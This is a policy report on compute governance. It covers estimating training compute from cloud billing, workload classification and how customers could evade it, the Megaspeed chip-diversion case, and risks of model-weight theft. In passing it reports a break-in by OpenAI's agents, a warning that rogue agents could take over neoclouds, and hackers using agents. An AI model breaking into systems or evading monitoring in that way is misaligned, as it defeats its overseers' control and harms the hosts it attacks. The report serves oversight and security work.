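Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips really deliver. It is well below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. An H100's peak is about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 90 days are 7.776 million seconds. For a customer at the November 2026 limit and 40% utilisation, this gives

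760 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

The same customer would need about 13 months to reach 10^25. Finishing in 90 days would take about 3,250 H100s, or 32,500 for 10^26.

The estimate depends on its assumptions. If the customer trains in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, every total doubles and the number of chips needed falls from 32,500 to about 16,000. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that performing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take around 60,000 H100s at 34% utilisation. The formula gives about 38,000 at that utilisation. The paper does not state the chip speed it used, but a peak of about 0.63 × 10^15 operations a second would fit its figure. An official comparing two such estimates should ask for all four inputs to avoid mistaking a difference in assumptions for a difference between customers.

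### Evidence in billing and usage records

A provider already has most of the data needed for the formula. Heim and seven co-authors examined what data cloud companies collect and whether it could show what a customer is doing without anyone reading the customer's code or files. Their study drew partly on interviews with six of these companies.

The bill alone shows which chips the customer rented, how many, and for how many hours. Multiplying these figures by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilisation gives what Heim and colleagues call the theoretical compute budget, the most computing the customer could have done. The customer can hardly falsify this figure without also falsifying what it owes. Counters in the chips, traffic to and from their memory, and electricity use allow a closer estimate of how much computing the chips actually did. That estimate is still only an upper limit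 on the computing used for any one model, because the customer may have trained several small ones.

Distinguishing training a model from serving it to users requires looking at how the chips are used. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on one task for weeks at a fairly constant rate. They exchange results in regular patterns, with little traffic to the outside internet. In a public service, demand rises and falls with the users' day, answers constantly go out over the internet, and each small group of chips works mostly by itself.

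Suppose a customer rents 3,000 H100s and says it runs a chatbot for online shops. The provider's records show that the chips are equally busy at noon and at four in the morning, that all the machines exchange data in the same pattern every few seconds, and that almost no data leaves the cluster. Training explains these records better than working through a backlog of documents, which could also produce a steady load and little outgoing data but would give the machines little reason to exchange so much data with each other. At 40% utilisation, the customer could have done at most 9.2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. The provider can work this out without opening any of the customer's files, and can ask the customer why its description does not fit the records.

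Heim and colleagues recommend a procedure like this. The provider lists the few chip configurations large enough to train a leading model and records how known workloads behave on them. It asks each customer using one of these configurations to declare its purpose, then compares the declaration with the records. Staff follow up on doubtful cases.

Automatic classifiers might do the comparison. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, a classifier trained on data from over 3,000 workloads distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Other researchers have classified workloads from electricity use alone, which could help a colocation operator that cannot see inside its tenant's machines. But the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers are more varied.

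Even a classifier with a 5% error rate will raise mostly false alarms when large training runs are rare. If a provider checks 10,000 workloads, ten of them large training runs, a classifier that errs 5% of the time in either direction will flag about 500 innocent workloads and nine or ten of the real runs. Checking only customers with enough chips for a large run avoids most of these false alarms. If there were forty such customers, with the same ten runs among them, there would be one or two false alarms, few enough to follow up by telephone.

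### How the records can mislead

The records are less reliable when a customer knows how the provider interprets them. The customer could vary its computing load artificially or send meaningless data over the internet to imitate a public service. Heim and colleagues expect these tricks to slow the work and make it more expensive, but a state might accept that.

A customer could also divide a training run among providers. If it trains for 30 days with each of three providers in turn, moving the partly trained model from one to the next, each provider counts only about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Each would still see 32,500 chips at work, so Heim and colleagues advise recording the rate of computing as well as the total. Splitting the run across three providers at the same time would hide the rate too, though the slow connections between them would hamper the training. Only somebody who compared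 all three sets of records would see the whole run.

Changes in how developers train models have made classification harder. *Governing Through the Cloud* judged classification feasible mainly for serving and for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the graded results. Much of that work is generating answers, so it can look like serving. The lack of outside users may distinguish it, but a classifier trained on data from older training runs could easily misclassify it.

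A company that owns its chips has no separate provider to keep the records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every workload with its type and chip-hours. They warn that the basic version would not be reliable for companies with a strong motive to cheat, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, the error for a developer with about 1.19 million H100-equivalents, as Anthropic had at the end of 2025, would be about 71,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two runs of 10^26 operations every 90 days.

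Even perfect records of a customer's computing would not reveal its purpose, because a model that designs vaccines and one that designs pathogens may use the same chips in the same way. Heim and colleagues see some hope in confidential computing, in which a protected part of the chip confirms a fact about a workload, such as which safety test the customer ran, and keeps everything else hidden. In 2024 nobody had fully validated this for commercial use. Until someone does, a provider that wants to know what a model is for has to ask the customer and judge the answer, as a bank does with a customer's explanation of an unusual payment.

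### Whether compute is a good proxy for danger

All these methods measure compute, and the amount of compute behind a dangerous model keeps falling. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined the results of many tests into one capability score and assumed that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

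Here *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. Comparing models that Meta had trained by the same recipe at different sizes gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

At that rate, a capability that takes 32,500 H100s today would take about 5,400 in a year and 900 in two years, not far above the November 2026 limit. But the estimate of *k* is based on only twelve models in three families, and its plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of three, under which the capability would still take 3,600 H100s after two years. It concludes that monitors must either cover more and more compute or cover a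 great deal from the start. The exact factor is too uncertain to base a rule on, but a threshold that stays fixed for five years is hard to defend under either estimate.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models it had released that year took under 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. Some of them had advanced the state of the art. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 alone may miss highly capable models. McCandlish added that because the rules relied on this threshold, they had not covered the Hugging Face break-in.

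Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the training compute threshold for large developers' models tenfold, to 10^25 operations. Anthropic expects to be affected more than most competitors because it thinks it trains models more efficiently, so the proposal is not an obvious attempt to escape regulation. But with training efficiency improving sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress.

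In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for most plans that rely on monitoring compute. One such plan would have let developers publish their training methods, on the assumption that authorities would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If leading models need less than 10^26 operations, that assumption may soon fail. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. The reply limits what the disclosure proves about the best models, but a threshold of 10^26 would still miss models that were already good enough to advance the state of the art.

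Limits based on measurements of the model, rather than its compute, also have problems. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed limits based on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on a capability index (137 against 149). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. A cloud provider would also need access to the customer's model to apply such a limit.

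The argument for still watching large compute applies regardless of any one training run. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of performance. For example, training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets those with the most compute achieve better results than before on the same budget. As long as performance has no ceiling, the largest spenders stay ahead, and their systems are likely to be the first to have new dangerous abilities. Overseeing these spenders therefore addresses the worst risks, "at least for a time".

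Total compute remains a good guide to who will lead in AI, even though the size of a single training run has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Anthropic's own figures fit this rather well. A run of 10^26 operations over 90 days would take less than 3% of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025. The rest went to experiments, other models and serving customers, and the experiments presumably produced some of the methods that let training use so little compute. A rule based on single training runs would miss many Claude models, while a register of large customers would list Anthropic near the top. McCandlish likewise still considers compute an important basis for AI research.

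ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models. A small criminal group would normally need longer to catch up, because it has far fewer chips than Chinese developers, who are themselves short of them. But the group would not have to wait if somebody published or stole a model's weights, and Pilz, Heim and Brown note that publication is irreversible.

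The advantage of the largest spenders also stops mattering once a weaker model is good enough for the attacker's purpose. Someone looking for flaws in hospital software needs only a model that can beat the hospital's defences. Defenders with stronger models can find and repair many such flaws first. That may help less in biology, where attack could be much easier than defence. For abilities that favour attackers in this way, a regulator needs to know what the leading models can do while only a few companies have them, and to use the months before those abilities spread to prepare.

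The buyer with 840 chips could not train a leading model. In 90 days it could do about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, a fortieth of the old trigger. It could run about twenty copies of a stolen model, or adapt any open model in a morning, but so could many honest companies of its size. Unlike them, it rented its chips under a dozen unrelated names, and the provider should ask about those names before it asks about the usage records.

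## Megaspeed: what each authority knew

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, grew in about two years from almost nothing into one of South-East Asia's largest buyers of Nvidia chips. American officials suspect that some of those chips went to China. Megaspeed denies this, and US prosecutors had announced no charges against the company by early December 2026. Nvidia, Singapore, Malaysia and the United States each held some of the records needed to check the suspicion. Enough dates are now public to show what each knew and when.

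### The company and its chips

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* attributes this to a New York Times investigation, which also found that Megaspeed committed in 2024 to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips within a year. Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, took a controlling stake in 2023 and left in August 2025, according to Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. She is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

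Anyone could look up Megaspeed's accounts in Singapore. The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Scandal* reports that the company's total assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024, while its liabilities rose from $22.9 million to nearly $3 billion. Almost all the growth therefore came from borrowing or unpaid bills. One lender was the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which made a loan through subsidiaries in June 2024 and is also Megaspeed's largest customer, according to Financial Times reporting cited in UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. In December 2025 Nvidia said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders and operated entirely outside China. Both statements may be true, but a customer check that looked only for Chinese owners would have missed a Chinese creditor that was also the largest customer.

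Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in other companies' data centres. One landlord was Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital. Bridge replaced Megaspeed with another cloud company, Zenlayer, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* gives the transferred capacity as 68.4 megawatts.

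At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, as in the Larkfield example, that is enough power for about 49,000 H100s. If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, $2 billion buys 50,000. This one lease could therefore have held roughly the whole order, though that does not prove it did. Megaspeed may also have bought much more than $2 billion worth. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Megaspeed had become Nvidia's largest customer in the region, and US officials had noticed that its imports did not match the capacity of the data centres it disclosed, according to Tom's Hardware.

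Megaspeed is accused of moving chips into China, which US rules forbid without a licence. It is also accused of keeping chips in Malaysia and Indonesia and renting them to customers in China over the internet, according to Cherney's Reuters summary of the Times report. Such remote rental was arguably lawful until BIS changed its rules in November 2026. Investigators could test the first accusation by counting the machines, but they would need a customer list to test the second.

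### Separate investigations, up to June 2025

The Commerce Department says it opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. The date comes from its 16 November 2026 joint statement with the Justice Department, which Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) goes through step by step. Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation in February 2025. They suspected several companies, including Megaspeed, of falsely declaring where servers were going.

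Singapore did not know of the American interest in Megaspeed until 24 June 2025, when BIS agents arrived to inspect the company, according to a Ministry of Home Affairs statement reported in The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). For about four months, two friendly governments were investigating the same company, and at least one did not know about the other's investigation.

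Singapore and Malaysia knew about the route by March 2025. That month, Singapore's home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, described a fraud case in which Dell and Supermicro servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," he said (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He had asked the United States for the suppliers' documents and Malaysia for any record of where the servers went next. Fortune (2025) reported the same month that Malaysia's trade minister had formed a task force on data centres because the United States wanted to be sure that servers with Nvidia chips ended up where they were meant to go.

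In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list in June. The joint statement does not give Nvidia's reason, but the timing suggests the request prompted the decision.

The inspection of 24 June was voluntary, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore bars Alice Huang, linked to Nvidia CEO, since February*. Singapore's police questioned Alice Huang the same day and impounded her passport. An inspection in Singapore could reveal little about the servers under investigation, because they had gone on to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. American officials also visited a Malaysian data centre and found controlled chips still in boxes, according to a letter in *Cotton to Lutnick* (Senator Tom Cotton's office, 2025) that relies on press reporting. Checking the serial numbers on a second visit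 a few months later would have shown whether the chips were only awaiting installation.

BIS has not published its findings. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that inspections and reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. Nvidia also said its own review had found none, but neither government has publicly confirmed Megaspeed's account.

### What happened after the inspection

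Malaysia closed part of the gap in July 2025, when it began requiring a permit to export, re-export or tranship high-performance American AI chips, though not to import them, as The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* explains. Chips that left Malaysia before then would therefore appear only in ordinary customs papers, if at all.

Reports differ on what the ministry later said about Speedmatrix. According to The Korea Times, it said the company "has never been cleared" of wrongdoing. Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*, a Romanian report, says the ministry stated that it never gave Speedmatrix a re-export permit. Both may be readings of the same ambiguous sentence, but the second would be far more useful to an investigator. If Speedmatrix never had a permit, any controlled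 chip it sent abroad after July 2025 left illegally, and the ministry would only need to count the chips still in the halls to see whether some had gone.

Meanwhile, Singapore was still trying to get records from Supermicro, which it says gave "limited cooperation". Its officials say they asked the US authorities for help on 7 July 2025, and the Justice Department and the FBI repeatedly from September, but received little. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to tell whether Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations. They returned her passport, warned her for playing down her role in the company, and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, although none of the six has been in Singapore since it began. This is Singapore's account, which the American joint statement does not address.

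#### Deliveries after the "no sell" decision

Cotton wrote in an October 2025 letter that Megaspeed had stopped ordering from Nvidia that summer. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*, the New York Times later reported that Speedmatrix kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips, either from Nvidia or through other companies, for eight months after the "no sell" decision. Both accounts can be true if the subsidiary or a reseller placed the later orders.

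Nvidia says in its defence that Commerce permitted the shipments. If so, Commerce approved deliveries to a group it was investigating. *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official for export controls, asked whether Nvidia's ban extended to Megaspeed's subsidiaries. The joint statement did not address his question. According to Gioino's *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (2026), a Republican senator has demanded the letters that Commerce sent to Nvidia, which should show what Nvidia had been told. Jensen Huang testified in December that he had learned at some point that Megaspeed was on the list, and that to the best of his knowledge the company had not diverted chips to China, according to Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12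 hours*.

#### The dispute in Washington

A simple way for Commerce to stop most sales to Megaspeed was to put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. White House and intelligence officials had pressed for action since autumn 2025, according to an Axios report summarised in IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer as Trump Officials Clash*. Axios's sources said that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, resisted because a listing might worsen trade tensions with China. They also said that he received a memo about Megaspeed from the secretary of state in May 2026. The report says that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, asked Lutnick on 5 November why the company was not listed, but Commerce denies that exchange.

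Bessent then made the disagreement public on 13 November, when he said on television that the Treasury, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had all favoured a listing, but that Commerce "has the pen". Hindustan Times' *Scott Bessent blames Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department for delay* quotes the interview. Bessent's account is first-hand, though he had an interest in blaming another department.

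### November 2026

On 10 November Malaysia's trade minister said that his ministry had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix and had no evidence that the company had broken Malaysian law. Three days later the ministry announced that it was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix's chips had left the country. The police are investigating too. No new evidence from Malaysia came out in those three days, but the story had become much bigger. Jensen Huang had resigned on 12 November after reports of a personal connection to Alice Huang, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. The connection makes Nvidia's review of December 2025 less convincing, because the company had cleared a large customer whose former head was close to its own chief executive.

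BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix, on 23 November. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but did not say that diversion took place. McGuire called the listing ineffective because BIS left out a provision that would have extended it to foreign-made chips, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). The new licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where all seven companies are located, probably makes up for part of that omission.

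Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Singapore also charged an executive that month over purchases of 917 servers. That prosecution is separate, so those servers don't count toward Megaspeed's total.

At the end of November, Bloomberg found Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which have always needed a licence for export to China, at a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 rack of 72 chips as security for a loan, and the lender's filing included the rack's serial number. Reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had built the rack. Gigabyte would not tell them who had bought it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Shanghai Shuoyao has said that it is one of Megaspeed's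 service providers and that the relationship is an ordinary commercial one. Engadget notes that Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed sent the chips to the site, though the filing establishes that they reached it. Gigabyte's sales records could identify the rack's buyer.

### Who held the missing records

| Question | Record that would help to answer it | Who held it | Who lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|
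| What did Megaspeed buy? | Sales records with serial numbers, including sales through server makers | Nvidia, Supermicro and other manufacturers | Singapore, which says it got little on Supermicro; BIS did not ask Nvidia until May 2025 |
| Did the servers reach Malaysia? | Singapore's export declarations and Malaysia's import entries | Each country's customs service | Each country lacked the other's half |
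| Was there room for them? | Leases, and electricity use by hall | Bridge Data Centres and other landlords | Nobody has said publicly that they compared these with sales |
| Did they leave again? | Re-export permits from July 2025, and customs papers before that | Malaysia | Singapore, which needed them to prove a false declaration |
| Who used them? | Contracts and login records | Megaspeed and Speedmatrix | Malaysia's trade ministry, which had no details of data centres' Chinese customers |
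| Who bought the Shanghai rack? | The manufacturer's sales record | Gigabyte | Anyone trying to trace the rack |

Some of this information was not in any government's files. Malaysia had no re-export permits before July 2025 and no customer lists from its data centres. Better cooperation would not have produced those records. The planned disclosure law should help with future shipments if it requires serial numbers.

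The problem between Singapore and the United States was that they did not share information. US authorities could have demanded records from Supermicro, an American company. They may have had reasons to hold back, such as protecting their own criminal case. But Singapore had a suspect within reach and held her passport for eight months, then let her go partly because it could not check the companies' declarations against records abroad.

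After June 2025, a lack of information was no longer the main problem in Washington. Commerce had asked for Nvidia's sales records, its agents had visited Megaspeed, and Nvidia had decided to stop selling to the company. Commerce still took another 17 months to list Megaspeed, on a ground that requires only a significant risk. The delay was probably not meant to avoid alerting the company, since BIS had already interviewed it. Commerce added no companies to the list between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), so it does not seem to have singled Megaspeed out for protection. A general pause would fit the reported worry about trade with China. That may have been a defensible policy, but more disclosure by cluster holders would not have changed it.

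An earlier listing would not have affected the chips Megaspeed already had, and someone still has to count those. Megaspeed says it has hired an American law firm to review its chips and verify that it complied with export controls. The result would be more credible if Malaysian officials checked it against the sellers' serial numbers, as in the Larkfield example. If nearly all the chips are in Malaysia or Indonesia, the smuggling allegation will have little support, and investigators can turn to how Alibaba used the chips and whether that was lawful at the time.

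## Judging which clusters are at risk of theft

The risk of theft depends more on what a cluster's chips hold and how well the companies there protect it than on where the chips have gone, which is what the Megaspeed investigators wanted to know. A regulator can use a register of holders and customers to learn what a cluster contains and get some idea of who might attack it, but the register has very little information about how well the contents are protected.

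### What thieves want

Model weights are the main target because they combine the results of all of a developer's spending on compute, data and research, as the American research organisation RAND (2024) explains in *Securing AI Model Weights*. To run a stolen model, a thief needs chips and knowledge of its architecture (how its parts fit together), which the weights may reveal. The developer cannot monitor a stolen copy, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute the altered model.

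Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. A leading model's weights already took up terabytes in 2024. An architecture is harder to guard because an engineer can remember it and many more employees need to know it. The same is mostly true of training methods, which have probably become more valuable now that Anthropic can advance the state of the art with training runs below 10^26 operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) includes research and software among the assets that developers should protect. It also includes the data that goes into a model, which an attacker could tamper with, and the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train an imitation.

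Designs for chips and data centres are also worth stealing, but companies presumably keep most of them on office networks, away from the cluster. Thieves can also take the chips themselves, but the holder will notice that they are missing, whereas copying weights leaves the original in place.

Criminals mostly want what they can sell quickly, such as logins. Google's incident responders found hijacked AI accounts running up over $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A rival company may want methods or designs. A state may want all of these and can spend years pursuing them.

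### RAND's five levels

Most discussions of AI security use a scale from RAND's report. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. It then defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. For example, a system at SL3 should stop attackers up to OC3.

The table combines RAND's levels with the size of a typical operation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) give the figures for the three lower categories. Thiergart and colleagues give the figures for the highest.

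| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | Some of the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Tight limits on access to weights, two independent layers of defence |
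| SL4 | Most standard operations of leading state agencies | Small enough for a top state to run over 100 a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations of the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND's definitions are weaker than the table may suggest. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers its level covers, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that no probability is attached to "likely", so two companies could both call themselves SL3 and face quite different risks. At SL5, a system can only plausibly be claimed to stop its attackers.

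RAND also listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. Attackers can exploit software flaws, use stolen logins, break the system that controls access, or bypass it by finding a less protected copy. They can also trick the AI software itself, eavesdrop on equipment, enter the building, tamper with something a supplier delivers, or bribe and threaten staff. Strong defences against one group of attacks do not make up for weak defences against another, so a regulator should be suspicious of an assessment that covers only hacking.

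The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 defences were enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. They also argued about limiting how fast data can leave a site. Such a limit works much better for a research site than for one that serves the public. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, copying them through a connection limited to one megabit a second takes about six months. But that connection could carry answers to only about 600 users at a time, at 50 tokens a second each and four bytes per token. A site with 60,000 simultaneous users would need a hundred times the capacity, and a thief who could use all of it could copy the weights in under two days.

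The sizes in the table may already be out of date because AI agents can now do some of an attacker's work. According to Inc. Russia, hackers who broke into Railway, a cloud platform for software developers, in October 2026 used agents to search for weaknesses, and Railway's engineers fought them for about 26 hours. If agents can replace several of RAND's ten professionals, a small group can now do what took a syndicate in 2024. A site that has not changed its defences since then may have dropped a level without anyone noticing.

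### Where developers stand

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The *SL5 Standard*, from a group that includes security staff from leading developers, aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The March 2026 draft starts with the work that takes longest, such as constructing secure buildings and getting chip makers to add security features. This early work is meant to let a developer switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

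Published estimates put today's leading developers about halfway up the scale. In an undated talk titled *Security*, Thiergart estimated that most had just finished SL2 and were getting to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3, which would not stop a state. Neither estimate comes from an audit. Thiergart works with people who know the companies from inside, but said that none of this was public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

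The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked. Both can be right if a leak by someone with lawful access does not count as theft. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence of safety. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

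### An insider at Google

The best-documented theft from a leading AI company was of designs. Between May 2022 and May 2023 Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied confidential files from the company's network to his personal account on Google's own cloud service. Counts of the files range from over 500 to over 1,000. They covered Google's AI chips, a networking component and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

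Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer that year, and that he founded his own company in China in 2023. Prosecutors said that while Ding was promoting the company in China, an intern used Ding's Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

A jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for stealing the trade secrets. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in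 restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A prison term of under a year will not deter many people who expect to start a company with what they steal. A register of clusters would not have helped catch Ding, since he had lawful access and took the files from Google's internal network. Google needed the insider programme that RAND requires at SL3, including someone to question why an engineer was uploading chip designs to a private account.

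### A developer's security depends on its hosts

Knowing who holds a cluster helps more when the security weakness is at a company other than the AI developer. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models mostly on machines that cloud companies own, so a developer may reach SL3 in its own offices and still depend on a host that hasn't reached it. RAND warns that a less secure copy of a model can undo an otherwise comprehensive defence.

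The break-ins at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for over 10,000 customers, show how an attack on one company can expose other companies' data. Fireworks discovered a first breach on 6 October 2026. On 23 October, criminals attacked an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines, and a day later they used that access to run their own program on the machines. According to Greig, they accessed internal data, billing information and customers' datasets.

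Inc. Russia reports that the stolen data also included model weights but does not identify the models. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, instead links partly built models to the earlier breach. Fireworks mainly offers openly released models, so the thieves probably got customers' adapted versions of them rather than a leading developer's secret weights. The December 2025 finding that nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of weights still needs an update.

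Some of Fireworks' customers were then affected. Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that their personal data was stolen. An attacker obtained an access key that the coding tool Cursor had given Fireworks, and later published a malicious extension. These customers may have had no contract with the cloud company where the second break-in began. A regulator with a list of that company's tenants and their large customers would have known whom to warn.

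A similar break-in hit several customers of Rackspace Spot, a cheap cloud service, in November. An intruder with stolen login details could read passwords and keys that customers kept there. A customer told Rackspace about the break-in a day later, and the company soon decided to close the service, according to TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026).

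Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has warned about neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI. "Neoclouds have limited cybersecurity," he wrote in September 2026, adding that rogue AI agents might take one over. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI (2026) has acknowledged, makes a takeover more plausible. But Sutskever gave no evidence about particular companies. CoreWeave and Nebius both describe extensive security measures, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS, IREN, CRWV At Risk?* A regulator should treat his remark as a reason to check these companies, but should not rate them all as less secure before doing so.

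A list of hosts will still miss some suppliers. In November 2025 an intruder broke into Mixpanel, which tracked how people used OpenAI's developer website, and stole the names and email addresses of some developers who build software on OpenAI's models. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*.

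### Ranking four clusters

A regulator that cannot inspect every site has to decide where to start. In this invented example, it gives the contents of each cluster a value from 0 to 100, where 100 stands for a leading developer's best unreleased model. It then estimates how many serious attempts at theft the site will face in a year and what share of them will succeed:

risk = value × attempts a year × share that succeed

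| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Contents | Value | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birkholt | 4,000 | A leading developer's current commercial model, on a small cloud company's machines | 70 | 1 | 5% | 3.5 |
| Ashmere | 500,000 | The same developer's next model, in training | 100 | 2 | 1% | 2.0 |
| Dunmoor | 10,000 | A start-up's own small models | 10 | 0.5 | 20% | 1.0 |
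| Coldwick | 90,000 | A retailer's product recommendations | 5 | 0.5 | 5% | 0.1 |

Birkholt comes first although it is the smallest. A list in order of size would have put it last and the retailer second.

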